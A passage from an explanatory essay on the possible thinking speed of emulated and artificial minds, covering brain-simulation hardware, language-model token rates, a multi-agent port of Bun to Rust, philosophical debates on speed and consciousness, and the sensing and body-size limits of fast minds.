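| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | analogue circuits | 0.001 seconds | 1,000 |
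| Fly brain on Loihi 2, sugar test | about 140,000 | single points | 0.012 to 0.054 seconds | 19 to 81 |
| Fly brain on Loihi 2, 40 spikes per second | about 140,000 | single points | 4.8 to 5.8 seconds | about 0.2 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | nearly 10 million | hundreds of compartments each | up to 32 seconds | 0.03 or more |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 86 billion | single points | not reported | unknown |

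More detailed neuron models run more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest spiking neuron model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time. A model that tracks the channels through which charged atoms cross the membrane needs a few hundred to well over a thousand, and dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations again. A machine that runs simple neurons at k = 100 might therefore run detailed ones slower than real time.

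Faster arithmetic alone would help the large simulations very little. LineShine's 18,432 nodes could in theory perform about 2,200 quadrillion operations a second, but CerebroSim sustained 24 quadrillion, or about one per cent. Most of the difficulty is in storing the connections and sending spikes to the right place. Zanichelli and colleagues also say the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains are memory and the links between processors. They estimate that one leading graphics processor is fast enough at arithmetic to simulate a whole mouse brain of fairly simple neurons, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has only 288 gigabytes.

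The links also limit how fast such a machine could run. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to travel one hop across LineShine's network. If neurons on different nodes have to exchange spikes every millisecond of brain time, k cannot exceed about 930, even with unlimited processors. Messages that make several hops lower the limit further. Reaching the much higher speeds that Drexler and Cannell had in mind would take a machine with its parts packed much closer together.

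The gap in total computing is even larger, because the human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 2,100 times as many as the simulated mouse cortex. Running it in the same detail at k = 1,000 would take about 67 million times the computing throughput of the Fugaku simulation (2,100 × 32 × 1,000). Purpose-built hardware could close part of this gap, since BrainScaleS-2 gets its speed from circuits that do one job. But nobody has shown that such circuits can be made detailed and numerous enough to simulate a human brain.

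Even a machine that fast could not simulate a particular person, because no one has mapped a whole human brain in enough detail. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Allen Institute expects the emulation of a human brain to be a few decades away. Missing knowledge of the brain is at least as large an obstacle as slow hardware, so the speeds in the table, though good evidence about computers, are only weak evidence about when a fast human-like mind could exist.

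### Why clock speed does not give a language model's speed

Erdil (2024) argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the clock speed of a chip doesn't show how fast a language model running on it thinks. These clocks tick about ten million times faster than neurons fire, and people sometimes conclude from this that the models think millions of times faster than humans.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a long series of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers. Erdil estimates that an A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, because it has to start the job and move the data. That is over 6,000 ticks of the chip's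 clock. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical model might have about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run in sequence. These 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds at the shorter time per multiplication and 20 milliseconds at the longer one, so the model can write at most about 1,100 tokens a second, or 50 if it uses the chip efficiently. At 50 tokens a second, the chip's clock ticks 28 million times for every token.

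If a step in the brain takes five milliseconds, as in the hundred-step argument, and an efficient matrix multiplication takes a tenth of a millisecond, the chip completes each step about 50 times faster. This comparison is rough, since a matrix multiplication and a round of neural firing do different things, but 50 is far below the ten million estimated from switching speed. Newer chips are faster, and engineers have found ways to reduce the delay, such as having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. Erdil's argument therefore doesn't set a permanent limit. It also doesn't refute the estimates based on switching speed, which assume a machine built to keep its steps short.

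Commercial services commonly generate text with large models at roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the models write 2,250 to 9,000 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 250, so the models write 15 to 60 times faster than people speak and 9 to 36 times faster than people read. Models take in text even faster than they write it, because they can process all the words of a prompt at once.

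These ratios are a poor measure of thinking speed. A person's mouth limits how fast they can talk, and much of their thinking never becomes words. A chess player may think hard for ten minutes and then say only "knight to f5". Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model that first writes 30,000 tokens takes five minutes to answer, so it may be slower than a person who sees the answer at once, or much faster than one who needs a week.

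Output per second is also a poor measure of thinking speed because it ignores the quality of the text. A small model usually writes faster than a large one, and a program that picks words at random can write faster than either. For a language model, as for any machine that doesn't copy a person, it makes more sense to compare how long the machine and a person take to do the same task equally well. Some tasks will have no speed ratio, because only the model or only the person can do them.

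A high total output can also come from many separate conversations. If a service writes 50 tokens a second for each of a thousand users, it produces 50,000 tokens a second, but no single train of thought runs faster than 50 tokens a second.

### How 64 copies of Claude rewrote Bun

Many workers can easily look like one very fast worker, as a recent software project shows. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used AI agents to move Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with about 50 workflows, which are planned sequences of jobs for the agents. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he has an interest in the project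 looking impressive.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, reports that Sumner split the work into four parts and had 16 copies of Claude work on each. These 64 agents rewrote all the code in about two days, and every change went through two critical reviews before they saved it. If all 64 worked the whole time, each finished a line about every 21 seconds on average. One programmer working alone would have had to port about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to finish in 11 days.

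A programmer translating familiar code might manage a line every 21 seconds for a while, though probably not with two reviews of each change and certainly not for 48 hours without a break. Together, the agents worked up to 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of work for one full-time employee. They finished quickly mostly because there were many of them and they could work through the night. They may also have been faster than people at particular steps, but we can't work out how much faster from the total.

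Porting is unusually easy to divide among many agents, who can translate different files at once because the old program already specifies what each part of the new one should do. Sumner wrote the first line of Bun in Zig in April 2021, so the port could reuse five years of decisions about how the program should work. Sixty-four agents could not have made those decisions in two days by dividing them up, because later decisions depended on how earlier ones had turned out.

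Some of the port could not be divided so neatly either. When the agents had finished rewriting, the new program did not compile, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a form it could run. Sumner had told the agents not to use Rust's build tool or any other slow command while they worked, so about 1,600 errors had built up. Fixing them took about another 12 hours. Rewriting and fixing together took only about two and a half of the 11 days.

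If a single mind at k = 1,000 had ported one line per subjective minute, the job would have taken it about 8,900 subjective hours, which is more than four working years but just under nine hours of objective time. It would have worked on every part of the program itself, so it could have used what it learned from the first file when it reached the last. It would probably still have made many errors if it couldn't compile the code, but fewer of them should have come from mismatches between parts of the program.

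To find out whether one of Sumner's agents thinks faster than a programmer, we would have to give both a task that can't be split up, such as tracing one fault through a long chain of causes, and see which finishes first.

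## Whether a sped-up mind stays the same inside

Suppose engineers run an emulation of a woman at k = 1,000. Whether she stays the same inside depends on what else they speed up. Sandberg writes that there would be no change if everything sped up equally, because people notice time mostly by seeing things change relative to one another. A little mathematics makes this claim exact and shows where it fails.

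### The same states in a thousandth of the time

Let x stand for the complete state of her mind, meaning every voltage, connection strength and chemical level in the emulation. Let u stand for everything that reaches it from outside, including signals from her body. A rule f gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Now take a second mind whose state after t seconds is the one that the original reaches after kt seconds, so that y(t) = x(kt). The chain rule of calculus gives

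dy/dt = k f(y, u(kt))

The factor k means every process inside has to run k times faster, and the term u(kt) means the input has to arrive k times faster too. If both conditions hold and the two minds start in the same state, the second passes through all the states of the first in the same order. At k = 1,000, it goes through an hour's worth of the first mind's states in 3.6 seconds.

A simulated person couldn't detect a uniform speed-up by paying attention. Her memories, moods and judgements of how long something took depend on the simulation's state, so they occur at the same points in the sequence of states. If she used to recite the alphabet in eight heartbeats, she would still count eight, because the recital and the heartbeats both take a thousandth of the time. A simulated wristwatch wouldn't reveal the change either, because any measurement of time compares one process with another,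 and speeding up every process equally doesn't change the ratios between them.

In a mind sped up 1,000 times, signal delays must be 1,000 times shorter. A signal that took ten milliseconds to cross the brain must take ten microseconds, so the speed of light limits the size of a fast machine. The effects of random noise build up with the square root of time, so for a speedup of k, the noise term in the equation must grow by √k while the other terms grow by k. A designer who multiplied all the terms by 1,000 would make the noise about 32 times too strong. A digital emulation avoids this mistake if it draws new random numbers at each simulated step, however fast the computer runs. With noise, the fast mind no longer repeats the exact states of the slow one, but any given train of thought is equally likely in both.

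A sped-up recording of the world would supply the right input only as long as she did exactly what the original did. If she asks a question the original never asked, something has to answer her. Her surroundings therefore need their own rule for how they change, which must also run k times faster. The input then arrives at the right pace without further adjustment.

### What the inhabitants of a fast world would notice

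In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a whole society of emulated people in a virtual world. He argues that if extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings at the same rate, they cannot tell unless they can observe the real world. If they can, they would see everything outside slow down, and the people there would seem slower but no less clever.

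Hutter quotes an argument of Yudkowsky's in which computer speed doubles after every two subjective years of work by the minds running on the computers. The first doubling takes two objective years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. If the doublings could continue forever, these minds would experience endless time within those four years. When they reach a speedup of 1,024, they have lived through twenty subjective years, and about 34 hours of the fourth objective year remain. Their own days feel as they always did, but the outside world seems to have almost stopped. Hutter thinks physics will probably rule out a real infinity. Signal delays alone would limit a brain-sized machine to a speedup of a few million.

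If outsiders record a world running k times faster than their own and play the recording k times slower, they see people talking at an ordinary pace. Hutter expects that they could follow the fast world this way for a while, with a growing lag. At k = 1,000, a recording made over one day of the outsiders' time takes 2.7 years to watch.

His conclusion holds exactly only if nothing outside the virtual world affects it, and a fault in the computer would. Suppose stray radiation corrupts something noticeable in the virtual world about once a week of ordinary time. At k = 1,000, the inhabitants would see such a fault about once every nineteen years. If they had kept records of faults from before the speed-up, they could work out k by comparing the two rates.

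Hutter also considers an agent that speeds up alone, which is equivalent to slowing down its environment. Such an agent receives less new information per thought but has more time to think about what it has, so he expects it to make better decisions, perhaps up to some limit. However, this agent is an abstract decision-maker that can use information whenever it arrives, while a human brain depends much more on timing.

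### A fast brain with ordinary input

Suppose the engineers speed up only the woman's brain, so that it gets u(t) when it needs u(kt), and a colleague starts talking to her. People speak about four syllables a second, so at k = 1,000 the syllables would begin about four minutes apart for her, and a fifteen-syllable sentence would take just over an hour. Words fade from short-term memory within seconds unless a person keeps repeating them to herself, so she would lose the first syllable long before the second arrived.

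She wouldn't actually hear either of them, because people hear nothing below about 20 vibrations a second. A speaking voice vibrates roughly 100 to 250 times a second, which for her would be a slow change in air pressure repeating once every four to ten seconds. Even the hiss of an "s", which reaches about 10,000 vibrations a second, would slow to about ten.

A device could store each syllable and play it to her at the speed she is used to. She would hear short, clear sounds separated by minutes of silence, and she could write them down, piece the sentence together and understand it. But she would lose the rhythm and stress that help a listener tell where one word ends and whether the speaker is joking. If the device waited for the whole sentence and then played it a thousand times faster, it would restore the missing condition, u(kt), for as long as the sentence lasted, though she would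 still have waited an hour to hear it.

The same mismatch arises between her brain and any part of her emulated body that the engineers leave at its old speed.

| Process left at its old speed | Normal duration | Duration for a brain at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From one syllable to the next | 0.25 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| Delay before the brain senses a movement | about 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
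| Time for half the adrenaline to leave the blood | about 2 minutes | about 33 hours |
| One day and night | 24 hours | 2.7 years |

If a loud noise frightens her, half of the adrenaline is still in her blood a subjective day later, long after she has forgotten the noise. Her need for sleep grows with her brain activity, so she is tired after sixteen subjective hours, which is 58 seconds of real time. If her body's daily rhythm still follows real time, its next night may be almost two subjective years away and last eleven subjective months.

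Movement goes wrong at much lower speeds. In a simple model, her brain corrects the position of her hand at a rate proportional to the error e that it sees, and it sees each error with a delay τ:

de/dt = −g e(t − τ)

The constant g measures how strongly the brain corrects, and τ is the body's delay. The hand settles on its target only if g × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With g = 5 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the product is 0.5, so the hand settles. If the brain alone runs k times faster, its corrections come k times faster while the body's delay stays the same, so the product becomes 0.5k. Once k passes about 3, each correction overshoots by more than the last. A real brain would probably learn to wait, as people do with a sluggish computer mouse, but that would be a change in its habits.

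Every part of her works properly in these examples. Her memory lasts the normal few seconds and her adrenaline the normal two minutes, but her memory runs on a faster clock than her adrenaline.

### Myers's objection to turning up the clock

The biologist P. Z. Myers raised a version of this problem in 2012 in response to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who had pointed out that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, whereas software minds could process information more rapidly by moving to faster hardware. Myers asked how anyone could speed up the computations "without disrupting the interactions between all of the subunits". He argued that nerve fibres and synapses differ in how they respond, neurons tire, and some cells respond to small differences in the timing of their inputs. He did not believe that one could simply speed all this up. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required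 for Uploading* (2013), a blog post about the dispute, reproduces his argument and the main reply to it.

Myers is right that brains depend on timing. Some synapses, for example, grow stronger if a spike reaches them up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it comes just afterwards. But in an emulation, both the spikes and the 20-millisecond window are part of the program, so running it faster shortens both intervals by the same factor. At k = 1,000, a spike that used to come 10 milliseconds early comes 10 microseconds early, which is still in the middle of the strengthening window, now 20 microseconds long.

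He would have been right about a machine that sped up the spikes but left the window unchanged. Twenty milliseconds of objective time would then contain 20 subjective seconds of activity. Synapses would strengthen between unrelated neurons that had fired many seconds apart, and the woman's memories would soon be jumbled. This could happen in brain-like hardware that combines fast circuits with some slower physical process, but it could not happen by accident in a program that calculates everything step by step.

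*Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* notes that a program's pattern of operations is the same on a processor running at 2 kilohertz as on one at 2 gigahertz, a million times faster. Similarly, if a computer simulates a car engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute, a computer twice as fast will show the engine turning 6,000 times in a minute of real time. The bearings don't overheat, because the simulated oil also flows twice as fast and the simulated minute is over in thirty seconds. To wreck the engine, someone would have to raise its speed within the simulation.

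Real programs sometimes fail on faster computers. Many programs written in Turbo Pascal in the early 1990s crashed on startup on processors made a few years later. They began by counting how many times an empty loop could run during one tick of the computer's real-time clock, and on a fast processor the resulting number was too big for the space the programmers had set aside for it. The programs were vulnerable because they compared their own speed with something outside them, and an emulation that did this would have the same weakness.

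*Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* quotes the main reply, from Carl Shulman, who writes on AI and brain emulation. Shulman thought Myers was picturing a fast brain model that takes its inputs from the real-time world. If the brain model runs in a virtual environment, engineers can speed up both by the same factor, and the same programs give the same results sooner. Chris Hallquist, whose blog post Myers was attacking, added that Sandberg and Bostrom's report on brain emulation, which he had recommended, has sections on simulating the body and its surroundings. Before Shulman's reply, Myers had told another commenter that the result would be a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank unless there was also a vastly accelerated model of the universe.

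She doesn't need a model of the whole universe. To stay sane, a person needs a body that feels right, somewhere to live and probably company. The simulation can leave out the individual atoms in a kitchen table, because nobody notices them. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers gives a similar answer to critics who think intelligence depends on having a body and a culture. He says the physical and cultural environment can be simulated along with the brain, though this may take more resources. The two simulated worlds on the BrainScaleS-2 chip, the game of Pong and the wandering insect, are very small examples of this at k = 1,000.

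How much more power a simulated world would need depends mainly on how many real companions it includes. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* assumes that simulating the surroundings takes little computation compared with the mind. That seems plausible for one person in a house and garden, but every real companion is another emulated brain running at the same speed. If emulation used as much energy per operation as the brain does, one person at k = 1,000 would need about 15 kilowatts, and a village of a thousand people would need 15 megawatts, not counting the surroundings.

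Shulman's reply succeeds, but he has to concede a lot. He grants that live conversation with ordinary people would be impractical at such speeds, and suggests that fast minds exchange text, audio and video files with slower ones instead. He also has to include the body in the simulation, since a brain without hormones and a heartbeat would lack some of its usual input. A simulated world contains only what its makers know how to put in, so, as Hutter notes, its inhabitants could not discover new physics. A fast physicist would have to have her experiment run outside the simulation and wait for the result.

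Myers did not believe that anyone could scan a brain well enough to emulate it, and the time-rescaling equations do not address this, one of his larger doubts. They compare a fast emulation with a slow one, not with the living person. If the emulation leaves out something that matters at k = 1, that will still be missing at k = 1,000.

### Dennett and Searle on slow minds

Functionalism is the view that something is a mind because of how its states arise from inputs and earlier states and what those states cause next, regardless of what it is made of. On the usual reading, speed doesn't matter either, because a description of what causes what doesn't include how long each step takes. A mind on a slow computer would be as much a mind as one on a fast computer. A functionalist could add durations to the description, but would have to explain why they belong there.

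The philosopher Daniel Dennett is a functionalist who thinks speed matters a great deal. He argued for this while attacking John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters. People outside think his answers come from a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to have a mind, because a mind knows what symbols mean and a program only arranges them.

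Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, begins with creatures in a flat, two-dimensional world. They could have brains even though the wires would have to cross, because signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. Such a brain would be slow, and Dennett thinks that could be ruinous, because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

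Dennett adds that only relative speed counts. If everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but it would be hopeless if moved into our universe. He wonders whether some people with Parkinson's disease are in a similar position, with brains that are terribly slow but otherwise normal.

Dennett's best example is a pair of machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans and string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so Dennett is willing to call it "literally a mind" but not the slow one. He denies that anything mysterious happens above some critical speed. Slowing the outside world down, if that made sense, would have the same effect as speeding up the beer cans.

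Dennett was thinking of minds that are too slow, such as the beer-can machine, which nothing can help to catch a ball. A mind that is too fast has time to spare, and could catch the ball easily with a device that stores its input and releases its commands at the right moment. Without such a device it may fail Dennett's test too, because his criterion is about the fit between a mind and its surroundings. A human brain at k = 1,000 that expects its hand to respond at once is no better at guiding an ordinary body than one at k = 1/1,000.

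Dennett even thought it quite likely that no digital computer could be fast enough to control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. He said Searle's supporters easily confuse this with Searle's own claim, which Dennett rejected, that no program by itself could produce mental states with meaning. Dennett's reason was that each neuron might be using its molecules as a tiny computer, and a machine might be unable to keep up. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that neurons could not gain speed this way, because a molecule's signal spreads through a neuron so slowly that any time gained would be lost.

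If D were true, every emulation would run below k = 1, and there would be no fast human-like minds. The evidence for D is weaker than it was. Dennett cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the best parallel machines of the time. The CerebroSim simulation has since sustained 24 times Sejnowski's figure, so D now depends almost entirely on the biology. The simulation doesn't refute D, because it models neurons as simple points and Dennett was worried about what goes on inside real ones.

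Searle thought all of this missed the point. He had told Dennett that the power to control behaviour is irrelevant by itself. He answered the chapter in an exchange in The New York Review of Books that followed his November 1995 review of Dennett's later work. He said Dennett had taken the Chinese Room to be about consciousness, when it is about understanding, conscious or not. He also said Dennett had assumed that whatever behaves as if it had a mind must have one, which is the assumption the thought experiment was meant to challenge.

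For Searle, then, speeding up a program can neither give it a mind nor take one away. If a computer at k = 1 only shuffles symbols, then at k = 1,000 it only shuffles them faster. On his view, an emulation of the woman might have no inner life, whether it ran fast or slow. His argument gives no reason to think a real brain would lose anything if all its biology could somehow run faster.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a third position, held by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, they might find us painfully slow, but that would hardly show that we don't understand the languages we speak.

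The disagreement between Dennett and Maudlin is partly about what words mean. "Intelligent" often means able to cope, and whether someone can cope depends on the problems she faces. A chess master who needs a week for each move will lose every timed game, though her moves may be excellent. Whether someone understands something doesn't depend on speed in the same way. It seems better to say that the beer-can machine understands a sentence after six weeks or so than that it would start to understand if the rest of the world slowed down.

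### Could consciousness depend on an absolute rate?

Both views leave open whether experience stops above or below some speed. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that Searle's Chinese Room slows a computation down until people no longer recognise it as understanding. He borrows a comparison from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which a man waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The waves he makes oscillate much too slowly for the eye to see.

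The magnet example could also support the view that absolute rates matter. Frequency matters in physics. X-rays damage living cells, while radio waves pass through them harmlessly, because constants of nature fix how much energy a wave of a given frequency can deliver at once. Consciousness might also depend on absolute rates, but nobody has found a constant that would determine which rates matter.

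It is also hard to say what an absolute rate of thought would be measured against. According to relativity, a traveller at 99.99995 per cent of the speed of light lives a thousand times more slowly than people on Earth, as they measure it. No one expects her to pass out, since every atom in her body has slowed down by the same factor. In a fast emulation, by contrast, thoughts speed up while the computer's atoms vibrate at their usual rate. The claim would therefore have to be that a conscious thought must take a certain amount of time compared with the physical processes underneath it. That is coherent, but I know of no evidence for it, and ordinary life offers a little evidence against it.

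Most chemical reactions in the body run two to three times faster for every ten degrees Celsius of warming. A brain at 39 degrees therefore runs many of its processes a third to a half faster than one at 35, and people are conscious at both temperatures. This difference is tiny compared with a thousandfold speedup, and the processes don't all speed up equally, so the comparison shows only that consciousness isn't limited to a very narrow range of speeds.

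Chalmers argues more generally, in *Response to Searle*, that two beings who function identically cannot differ in consciousness. If they could, he says, a person's experience might change massively without her being able to notice. Searle offered patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, as a counterexample. Chalmers replied that these cases are irrelevant because the patients function differently from other people.

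His argument carries over to speed if a uniform speed-up leaves a mind's functioning the same, as the equations suggest. Suppose engineers raise k from 1 to 1,000 while the woman looks at a red curtain, speeding up everything around her too, and her experience fades away at k = 500. Her states still follow in the same order, so she still thinks the curtain is as bright as ever, and says so. She would be completely wrong about her own experience, even though her reasoning and attention were working properly.

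This makes an absolute threshold implausible but doesn't disprove it. Searle holds that a system can behave exactly like a conscious being without having any experience, so he could accept the faded curtain. No test of what she says or does could settle the matter, because she would behave the same either way. The same applies to felt duration. She will judge that an hour has passed after each subjective hour, and anyone who thinks it might feel shorter has to explain why she never notices.

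### How much mismatch a human-like mind can bear

Real speed-ups will rarely be uniform, but people already tolerate some mismatch. They can follow a recording at half speed, though it sounds deep and tedious, and callers on a satellite link get used to a half-second delay. If the woman's brain alone ran faster, she would probably still manage at k = 2, though the world would seem sluggish and her hands clumsy. At k = 3 the simple model of her hand is close to its limit. At k = 10 she hears the syllables of ordinary speech two and a half seconds apart, as a low rumble. Somewhere in this range, far below the speeds that interest Drexler or Bostrom, an unaltered human brain with ordinary input stops working as a human mind normally does.

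If her body and surroundings speed up with her, this limit disappears. She can be as human-like at k = 1,000,000 as she was at k = 1, provided that the emulation was good to begin with and the hardware preserves all the timing ratios. She will still change over time, as everyone does, but the effects of a very long life are a separate question from the effects of speed.

Most proposals fall between these two cases. A fast mind that does useful work for ordinary people needs some contact with them, so some of its input has to come from the slow world. That need not damage the mind if each message is stored until it is complete and then delivered at the mind's own pace, like a letter. She would live among equally fast neighbours and receive stored messages from her old colleagues, with a little over an hour of her time between one spoken sentence and the next.

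## Senses, bodies and tools in a slow world

Stored messages are enough for a mind that only exchanges news with the physical world. If it has to act there, say by picking up a teacup, it depends on a feedback loop. Light from the cup reaches a sensor, the mind decides where to move the hand and sends a command, the hand moves, and the sensor registers the result. A faster mind spends less time on the decision, but the rest of the loop takes just as long.

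### Dim light and slow sound

Sandberg writes that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor. If light of intensity I falls on a sensor that takes f readings a second, each reading receives energy proportional to I/f. A mind at k = 1,000 needs a thousand times as many readings in each ordinary second to see as smoothly as a person does, so each reading gets a thousandth of the light.

Lux measures how brightly light falls on a surface, and a well-lit office has about 500 lux. In that office, a mind at k = 1,000 would receive as much light per subjective second as a person receives per second at half a lux, which is somewhat brighter than the light of a full moon. To a mind at k = 1,000,000, the office would be about as dark as a moonless night under the stars. Direct sunlight, at 100,000 lux, would look like a dim corridor to the first mind and like moonlight to the second.

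The noise arises because light arrives as separate photons at random times. If a reading catches N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one reading to the next. When each pixel of a camera collects 10,000 photons, the count varies by 1 per cent, which is too little to see. At k = 1,000, each pixel collects ten photons, the variation is about 32 per cent, and the picture is very grainy. At k = 1,000,000, about 99 pixels in 100 collect no photons.

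Sounds drop in pitch for a faster mind, as they did for von Baer's 29-day man. At k = 1,000, a 1,000-hertz tone becomes one cycle per subjective second. To make a sound that this mind hears as 1,000 hertz, a loudspeaker must vibrate a million times a second. Air absorbs sound at that frequency so strongly that it loses half its power within about two centimetres.

Sandberg concludes that fast senses need intense, high-frequency signals or very broad sensitivity. Making the office a thousand times brighter would take 500,000 lux, five times direct sunlight, which is unpleasant but possible. Lighting it for a mind at k = 1,000,000 would take more than a megawatt per square metre even with efficient lamps, enough to set the desk on fire.

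Leaving the shutter open for longer is usually easier. A camera that takes fifty bright pictures a second gives a mind at k = 1,000 a new picture every twenty subjective seconds, and someone walking across the room moves only about three centimetres between pictures. This method fails for fast events. A musket ball would travel eight metres between pictures, so von Baer's 29-day man could have followed one only in extremely strong light.

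### The wait for a hand

An actuator is a part that turns a command into movement, such as a motor or a muscle. Sandberg estimates how many processor cycles pass between sending it a command and receiving a response, using its size L, the speed v of the signals and the processor's frequency f. His paper prints the answer as 2L/vf, which cannot be right. L/v is a time in seconds, and dividing it by a frequency gives seconds squared. It would also mean that a faster processor waits fewer cycles for the same arm. The number of cycles is the waiting time multiplied by the frequency:

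delay in cycles = 2Lf/v

This covers only the signal's journey there and back. Large objects also tend to respond more slowly than small ones, so Sandberg adds a sluggishness K, the extra seconds of delay for each metre of size. With the same correction, his second formula becomes:

delay in cycles = (2/v + K) × L × f

Replacing f with k gives the delay in subjective seconds. For example, a robot arm one metre long might take a tenth of a second to move, with signals that travel at 200,000 kilometres a second. At k = 1,000, the movement takes 100 subjective seconds. The signal's round trip takes ten nanoseconds, or ten subjective microseconds, which is too short to notice. Better wiring would barely help, because almost all the delay comes from moving a heavy object.

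If K is still 0.1 seconds per metre, the arm must be only a millimetre long to reduce the delay at k = 1,000 to a comfortable tenth of a subjective second.

### Hanson's millimetre-tall workers

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) reaches a similar size by a different argument. He calls an emulated human mind an em, and one that runs at k = 1,000 a kilo-em. He says a kilo-em would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control.

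His reasoning, which he also sets out on his blog Overcoming Bias, starts from resonance periods, the times that body parts take to swing naturally. The small movable parts of a human body have periods of a fraction of a second. Human reaction times are about the same, he argues, because reacting faster would sometimes help but would take too many resources. Smaller bodies have shorter periods, so they suit faster brains.

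How much smaller the body must be depends on what makes the limb swing back. If the limb behaves like a springy rod, its period is proportional to its length, so a rod of the same material a thousandth as long vibrates a thousand times faster. A body 1.7 metres tall would have to shrink to 1.7 millimetres, so Hanson's figure holds.

A limb that swings under gravity follows a different rule:

period = 2π√(L/g)

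A 90-centimetre leg, treated as a weight on a string, swings back and forth in 1.9 seconds. A 0.9-millimetre leg takes 0.06 seconds, which a mind at k = 1,000 would experience as a minute. To swing a thousand times faster than the 90-centimetre leg, a leg has to be a million times shorter. The em would then be 1.7 micrometres tall, which is a thousand times shorter than Hanson's, about the size of a bacterium, and too small to hold a brain.

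Hanson recognises that gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to a kilo-em whose body is also a thousand times smaller than a human's. A tiny teacup dropped from a height of one millimetre would take 14 subjective seconds to land. Walking would hardly work, because it depends on gravity to bring the body back down at each step. Wind would be a hazard, because an em's weight shrinks with the cube of its height, while the surface exposed to the wind shrinks only with the square.

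Running animals follow the gravity rule more closely than Hanson's. *Scaling stride frequency and gait to animal size* (1974) compared animals from mice to horses as they change from a trot to a gallop, and found that smaller animals take more strides per second. A mouse takes about seven and a horse about two, although the horse is roughly thirty times as long. If stride time were proportional to length, the mouse would take about sixty. Wings fit Hanson's rule much better, since air and elastic tissue affect them more than gravity does. A hummingbird beats its five-centimetre wings about 50 times a second, and a mosquito beats its three-millimetre wings about 600 times, so a kilo-em would probably do better to fly than to walk.

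Small animals also tend to have shorter nerve delays and faster senses. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, an elephant's limb is a hundred times as long as a shrew's but its nerve signals travel less than twice as fast, so they take about fifty times as long to arrive. Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World* describes a comparison of species in which those with the finest time perception tended to be smaller and have faster metabolisms. The effect is modest, though. A fly is a couple of hundred times smaller than a person but can detect flicker only about four times as fast.

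### Bigger bodies, smaller brains

A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that making a normal-sized body faster might be more practical than making a small one. A faster body works for modest speedups. Suppose a hand moves half a metre in half a second, with a top speed of two metres a second. At a speedup of 10, the top speed is 20 metres a second, slower than a good baseball pitcher's hand. At a speedup of 1,000, it is two kilometres a second, about six times the speed of sound, and a steel arm swung that fast would tear itself apart. A forearm and hand weighing 1.5 kilograms would carry three million joules at that speed, as much as 700 grams of TNT, and would have to stop by the end of the reach.

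Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on emulated people, used Drexler's designs for molecular computers to estimate that a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall could hold a brain running 260 times faster than a human one, with a body that could keep pace. It would use 16 watts, and Hanson expected it to glow like Tinkerbell. A person shrunk to that height would have about 27 square millimetres of skin, which would have to reach roughly 1,500 degrees Celsius, about the melting point of steel, to radiate 16 watts, and skin that hot would glow. He suggested living underwater to keep cool, or using bigger, slower bodies with more efficient computers.

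If the brain only just fits in a body seven millimetres tall, it will not fit in a kilo-em's body. That body is 1.7 millimetres tall and needs almost four times the computing power in a head with about one-seventieth of the volume. The kilo-em would also see poorly. Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so a pupil three micrometres wide would blur any detail smaller than about twelve degrees across, which is wider than a fist at arm's length.

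Hanson's 1994 essay offers a way around both problems. The brain stays in one place, controls a remote body through a fast connection, and sees through cameras, which can be any size. The body then has to stay close enough to the brain for signals to reach it in time.

### Fifteen kilometres and fifteen metres

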